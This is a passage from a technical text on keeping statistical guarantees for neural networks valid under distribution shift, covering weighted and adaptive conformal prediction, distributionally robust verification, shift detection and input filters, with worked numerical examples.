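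A failure-rate estimate holds only for the input distribution the tester sampled from. For any other distribution, it is just a starting point for the bounds above. This applies to random testing, including road tests of driverless cars, and to importance sampling and splitting. Any counterexamples the tester found remain valid under any distribution.

Coverage in conformal prediction depends on the relation between inputs and labels as well as on the inputs. If doctors change the definition of a disease, coverage can fall even though the patients are the same. Assuming exchangeability does not require knowing the distribution, which makes the method easy to use, but it also means that the procedure does not detect when the assumption fails.

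The last column of the table shows the most that a total variation distance of 0.01 could do to each guarantee.

| Guarantee | Depends on the input distribution? | What survives any shift | Worst effect of a distance of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing certificate for one input | No | The radius and the error chance δ | None |
| Certified accuracy of 50% | Yes | The certificate of each image | Falls to 49% |
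| Failure rate of 10^−6 | Yes | Counterexamples already found | Rises to 0.010001 |
| Conformal miss rate of 10% | Yes, and on how labels relate to inputs | No limit on the miss rate | Rises to 11% |

A shift of this size barely matters to a user who expects one miss in ten, but it makes a certified rate of one in a million almost meaningless. A tester who certifies a smaller failure rate therefore has to know more precisely which inputs the network will receive.

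## Correcting for a changed input distribution

When a developer expects deployed inputs to differ from the test data, the simplest way to restore a guarantee is to label a fresh sample of deployed inputs and calibrate again. With 999 new examples, conformal prediction regains its 90% coverage on average, whatever caused the shift, and keeps it until the distribution changes again. Other methods are for developers who have few new labels, receive them one at a time, or need a guarantee before deployment.

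| Remedy | What the developer needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate again | A labelled sample of deployed inputs | Average coverage on deployed inputs |
| Reweight the old calibration set | The density ratio, and labels that still depend on inputs in the same way | Average coverage on deployed inputs |
| Give recent examples more weight | A rough idea of how fast the distribution drifts | Average coverage, minus a loss that grows with the drift |
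| Move the threshold after each error | The correct label after every prediction | The long-run miss rate, for any sequence of inputs |
| Verify for a family of distributions | A family that contains the deployed distribution | A limit for every distribution in the family |
| Restrict the inputs | A filter with a known error rate | The original limit, plus the filter's error |

### Reweighting the calibration set

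Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, study shifts in which the inputs change but the probability of each label for a given input does not. Let w(x) be the density ratio of deployed to calibration inputs at x. Ordinary conformal prediction counts all n calibration scores equally. The weighted version gives the score of example i the share

w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)),

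where x is the new input. The new input's own share goes to an infinite score, because its label is unknown. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated shares reach 1 − ε, and coverage on deployed inputs is then at least 1 − ε on average. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter.

The road-sign classifier's prediction sets cover 98% of daytime photographs and 58% of night photographs. Overall coverage is 90% when 80% of driving is by day, but falls to 78% in a country where half the driving is at night. Night photographs are 2.5 times as common there and daytime ones 0.625 times as common, so a night photograph should count four times as much as a daytime one. If daytime photographs have weight 1 and night photographs weight 4, a calibration set of 799 daytime and 200 night photographs has a total weight of 1,599. A new night photograph raises the total to 1,603, of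 which at most a tenth, or 160, may lie above the threshold.

Sixteen daytime and 83 night scores exceeded the old threshold, with a combined weight of 348. The method raises the threshold until the weight above it is at most 156, which could leave, for example, 4 daytime and 38 night scores above it. The miss rate is then about 0.5% by day and 19% at night, which averages to just under 10%. Night drivers are still worse off, because the guarantee covers only the average over the new mix.

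Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, each with five inputs. They created a shift by resampling the test data. Across 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted examples instead of the target 90%, and the weighted version covered 90.8%.

They also tried estimating the density ratio from unlabelled inputs. A classifier learns to tell deployed inputs from calibration inputs, and if it gives x a probability p̂ of being a deployed input, then p̂/(1 − p̂) is proportional to the estimated ratio. Coverage was 91.0%. The test was favourable because each input had only five variables and one of the two classifiers could represent the true ratio exactly. In Lee's supply-chain study, a classifier separated old and new records almost perfectly, so the odds were too extreme to use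 as weights.

#### When a few examples carry all the weight

Uneven weights make the threshold less reliable, as if the calibration set were smaller. A common formula for the effective sample size is

(w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ))² / (w(x₁)² + … + w(xₙ)²).

For the road signs, this gives 639 instead of 999, a modest loss. The loss can be much larger in high dimensions. In the earlier example of a full-size photograph with independent coordinates, the total shift was 3.88 standard deviations. The average squared weight is then exp(3.88²), or about 3.4 million, so matching 1,000 ordinary calibration examples would take about 3.4 billion.

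With only 999 calibration images, coverage would still be at least 90%, but the prediction sets would be useless because they would usually contain every possible label. A typical deployed image has a weight of about 1,900, while the weights of the 999 calibration images usually sum to a few hundred. The new image's infinite score then has far more than a tenth of the total weight, which makes the threshold infinite.

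*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies the coverage that one particular calibration set provides. It proves that a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which is the variance of the density ratio, is intrinsic to the shift, so a better formula cannot remove it. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) limits the harm from the shift by capping the weights. Capping undercounts the inputs most typical of deployment, so the method uses a slightly higher coverage target to compensate.

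*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that weights estimated with a simple parametric model of the ratio can give more stable results in large samples than the true weights. This can happen when the calibration inputs are also used to fit the model.

Developers often reduce the dimension of the input before estimating the density ratio. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, classify the paths of moving systems. They represent each path by p numbers and compare its distance to nearby training paths with its distance to nearby deployment paths. The ratio of these distances, raised to the power p, estimates the density ratio, which they use as a weight. They also monitor the effective sample size to judge whether further adaptation is likely to help. The exponent magnifies errors. With p = 50, a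 ratio of distances that is 10% too large makes the weight 117 times too large. The method caps the weights for stability, but the theorem on exact coverage assumes the true density ratio.

Developers can simplify the problem more reliably when they know what caused the shift. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of a population whose ancestry has changed, which changes thousands of genetic measurements. If the measurements for people of a given ancestry are distributed as before, the density ratio depends on ancestry alone. For the same reason, the road-sign calculation needs only the share of driving at night, provided that night photographs in the new country resemble those in the old one.

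### Giving recent examples more weight

Sometimes a developer expects the distribution to drift but cannot say how. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let the developer choose weights w₁, …, wₙ between 0 and 1 in advance, usually with higher weights for newer examples. They prove that coverage falls below 1 − ε by at most

(w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

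Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the list of conformal scores before and after swapping example i with the new example. If the examples are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of those two examples.

Suppose the distribution drifts by a total variation distance of 0.0001 with each new example. With 1,000 equally weighted examples, the bound on lost coverage is about 10 percentage points. If each example instead has 0.99 times the weight of the next newer one, the bound falls to 2 points, but the threshold varies more because it depends on the equivalent of only about 200 examples. With the same weights, the bound after a sudden change is 37 points once 100 new examples have arrived and 5 points after 300.

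Barber and colleagues tested these weights on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of the transfers, against a target of 90%. The weighted version covered 89.0%, with intervals 7% wider. Weighting recent data in the prediction model as well raised coverage to 89.3% and made the intervals 7% narrower than those from ordinary conformal prediction. When they shuffled the records, which removes any drift, all three methods covered about 90%.

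If the examples are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero, so these weights still guarantee coverage of at least 1 − ε. Weights based on wrongly estimated density ratios do not guarantee this.

However, the loss is additive, so the bound is of little use for very low miss rates. The developer also has to believe that the drift is slow. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage on a distribution that bears no resemblance to the calibration data.

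### Moving the threshold after each error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop all assumptions about the distribution. Their method adjusts the miss rate it aims for after each prediction. Let εₜ be the rate used at step t, and let errₜ be 1 if the prediction set missed the correct label and 0 otherwise. The update is

εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + γ(ε − errₜ),

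where γ is a step size, 0.005 in their experiments. With a target of ε = 0.1, each miss lowers εₜ by 0.0045, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore cancels nine successes.

If εₜ falls below 0, the method returns every label and cannot miss, so εₜ rises again. If εₜ exceeds 1, the method returns an empty set, which always misses, so εₜ falls. Therefore εₜ stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Summing the updates over T predictions shows that the number of misses differs from εT by at most about 1/γ. Starting from ε₁ = 0.1, the observed miss rate is within 181/T of the target, which is within one percentage point after 18,100 predictions. The bound holds for every sequence of inputs, including one that an attacker chooses.

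Gibbs and Candès used the method to predict the daily volatility of 12 stocks, refitting the model on the previous 1,250 trading days. With a fixed target rate, coverage fell far below 90% for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rule, coverage over two-year windows varied no more than it would if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss.

A larger γ speeds up the response to a shift but makes the prediction sets fluctuate more. The original theory suggested matching γ to the speed of the shift. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), a follow-up by the same researchers, notes that much of this theory assumes a fixed reference distribution for the scores, but a user facing a shift should keep updating that distribution.

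The guarantee holds for the long-run average, not for each prediction. After an abrupt change, the classifier could miss 23 times in a row before the prediction sets grow to include every label. A system that returns every label nine times in ten, and an empty set otherwise, also meets the 10% error target. In Lee's supply-chain data, the adaptive rule raised coverage by 48 to 72 percentage points on the three tasks where coverage had collapsed. On one of those tasks, the sets then contained 74% to 89% of the 459 possible labels. Lee considered only one of the three still usable.

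The rule is also unsuitable for very low miss rates. With a target of one in a million and γ = 0.005, a single miss makes the method return every label for about the next million inputs. And it needs the correct label after every prediction, which is automatically available for stock prices and electricity transfers but not for images from a car's camera.

### Guarantees for a family of distributions

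A developer who has no data from deployment can try to prove a property for many input distributions at once. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021) formally defines this task as showing that the required property of the network's output holds for every distribution in a given set.

Dutta, Caprio and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*, apply this idea to simulated robots. They want a lower limit on a robot's performance that holds with high probability for many distributions of its starting state. Their method has four steps:

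1. Run the simulator from random starting states and record the robot's performance.
2. Train three small networks to predict performance from the starting state. The highest of the three predictions is the upper estimate and the lowest is the lower estimate. Together they form an "imprecise neural network".
3. Use a formal verifier, Sherlock, to find the state at which the two estimates differ most. Run 200 simulations near it and retrain the networks. Repeat this step 20 times.
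4. Use Sherlock to find the smallest lower estimate in the explored regions, and subtract a safety margin.

The verifier analyses only the small prediction networks, not the simulator or the robot's controller. This keeps the search feasible for robots with up to 47 input dimensions.

The result covers every distribution of the form (1 − a)P + aQ, where P is a mixture of uniform distributions over the explored regions, Q is any distribution, and a is between 0 and 1. For each of these distributions, performance exceeds the limit with probability at least 1 − 1/λ, where λ scales the safety margin. Dutta and colleagues used λ = 20, which gives a probability of at least 95%. Their training loss penalizes outcomes outside the two estimates and a wide gap between the estimates. At the loss's minimum, the average distance by which outcomes fall outside the estimates is small enough to give the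 95% by Markov's inequality, which bounds the chance that a nonnegative quantity greatly exceeds its average.

The theorem assumes that the true distribution belongs to the family, that the family is compact (which ensures that a worst case exists), and that training has minimized the loss for the worst distribution in the family. Training on 4,200 simulations cannot confirm the last assumption. The share a also matters, because Q may put all its probability on one starting state. If the robot always falls below the limit from that state, the 95% guarantee can hold for the whole family only if a is at most 5%. For a larger a, the guarantee implies that no such state exists, and a few thousand simulations are weak evidence for that in 47 dimensions.

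The tests used ten simulated systems from the MuJoCo collection, ranging from a pendulum with 4 input dimensions to a humanoid with 47. Dutta and colleagues checked each limit with 20,000 starting states drawn uniformly from the whole set, and performance exceeded the limit in more than 99% of runs.

They also compared prediction intervals when the test distribution differed from the one used for calibration. Their intervals covered 99% to 100% of outcomes. Those of ordinary conformal prediction covered 91% to 100% and fell below the 95% target for six of the ten systems. However, the shift was mild. It lowered the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction by at most two percentage points, so the experiment provides little evidence about larger shifts. The higher coverage also came partly from wider intervals, which were 35 times as wide for the pendulum, though slightly narrower for a hopping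 robot.

#### Partly known probabilities

Other verifiers calculate guaranteed bounds from incomplete information about the inputs. *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) allows for uncertainty both in the distribution of each input and in how the inputs depend on one another. This dependence can greatly affect the failure rate. Suppose a network fails when two sensors are faulty at once, and each is faulty 1% of the time. If the faults are independent, the failure rate is 0.01%, but without that assumption it could be anything from 0 to 1%.

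These bounds do not depend on a trained surrogate or on which samples happen to be drawn. *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks* demonstrates a related method on the ACAS Xu networks, whose inputs have far fewer dimensions than a photograph.

### Detecting shifts and auditing models

Many operators monitor incoming data and intervene when it changes. Lee's supply-chain study used three standard detectors: a kernel test that compares two samples, a classifier trained to tell them apart, and the population stability index, which credit-scoring firms use. All three raised an alarm on all eight tasks, and their readings had a rank correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss of coverage, so an alarm may not indicate which models need attention.

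One reason is that large samples make even harmless changes detectable. Lee also counted a stability index above 0.002 as a shift, while the conventional threshold is 0.1. A higher threshold might have prevented some alarms, but given the low correlation, it would not have reliably identified the failing models.

Lee's own warning sign, the share of a model's decisions attributable to its most important feature, did better. On eight datasets from other fields, a threshold of 40% flagged a model whose coverage fell by 82 percentage points, but missed a network-intrusion model whose coverage fell by 16 points on average. The test was limited because four of the eight datasets had no real shift.

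Retraining is not dependable either. Retraining every quarter raised coverage by 19 percentage points on one of the three worst tasks and 16 on another, but only from 0% to 2% on the third. Each figure comes from a single training run.

A small labelled sample from the new population is more useful than a warning that the input distribution has changed. Zhou and colleagues split such a sample in two, train their audit model on one part and calibrate it on the other. Since the calibration examples come from the new population, average coverage holds without any assumption about the shift.

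The guarantee for groups is weaker. If the audit model puts 2% of inputs on the wrong side of a reliability level, coverage in a group that makes up 20% of the population can fall 11 points below a 90% target. Auditing therefore helps most when the model's failures follow a pattern that a few hundred labels can reveal.

### Restricting what the system accepts

A developer can restrict the inputs to those the guarantee covers instead of adapting the guarantee to the inputs. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) advises readers to check whether the distribution in a verification problem arises naturally or whether the verifier constructed it, for instance by sampling uniformly from a set.

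Physical limits usually determine which inputs are possible, but not how probable they are. If a sensor can report only values between 0 and 10, a worst-case proof can use that range, but the readings need not be uniform within it. The distribution is known when the developer controls the randomness, as with the noise in randomized smoothing. Exchangeability can also hold by design. If a hospital wants to label ten million archived scans, it can draw its calibration set at random from the archive, which makes the remaining scans exchangeable with that set.

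Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues argue that rapid progress in generative models makes it reasonable to assume a statistical model of a network's inputs. A verifier could then sample as many inputs as necessary. But a failure rate measured on generated images applies to real ones only to the extent that the two distributions match.

A filter can, in principle, restore the original distribution exactly. If the road-sign system accepts every daytime photograph and a random quarter of the night photographs, the accepted photographs are again 80% daytime and 20% night. The system then rejects 37.5% of all photographs, including three-quarters of those taken at night, so it needs a fallback for them. This kind of filter also requires the density ratio, which is difficult to estimate.

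A more common filter rejects inputs that look unfamiliar. Suppose 1% of inputs come from an unfamiliar source, and the filter rejects 99% of these while accepting 95% of the familiar ones. About one accepted input in 9,400 is then unfamiliar. If the network fails on all of these, a failure rate of 10^−6, measured on accepted familiar inputs, rises more than a hundredfold, to about 1.07 × 10^−4. The same unfamiliar inputs would raise a conformal miss rate of 10% by only about 0.01 percentage points.

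To add no more than 10^−6, the filter may let through only about one unfamiliar input in 10,000. To confirm this with 99.9% confidence, the filter must reject all of roughly 70,000 unfamiliar test inputs. These test inputs must also represent the unfamiliar inputs that will arrive in deployment, which the developer knows least about.

An attacker can look for inputs that pass the filter and still make the network fail, so the filter needs a worst-case guarantee. *Make Sure You're Unsure* addresses part of this problem by verifying that a network assigns low confidence to every label on unfamiliar inputs, even after small perturbations. The proof covers only the unfamiliar inputs specified for verification.
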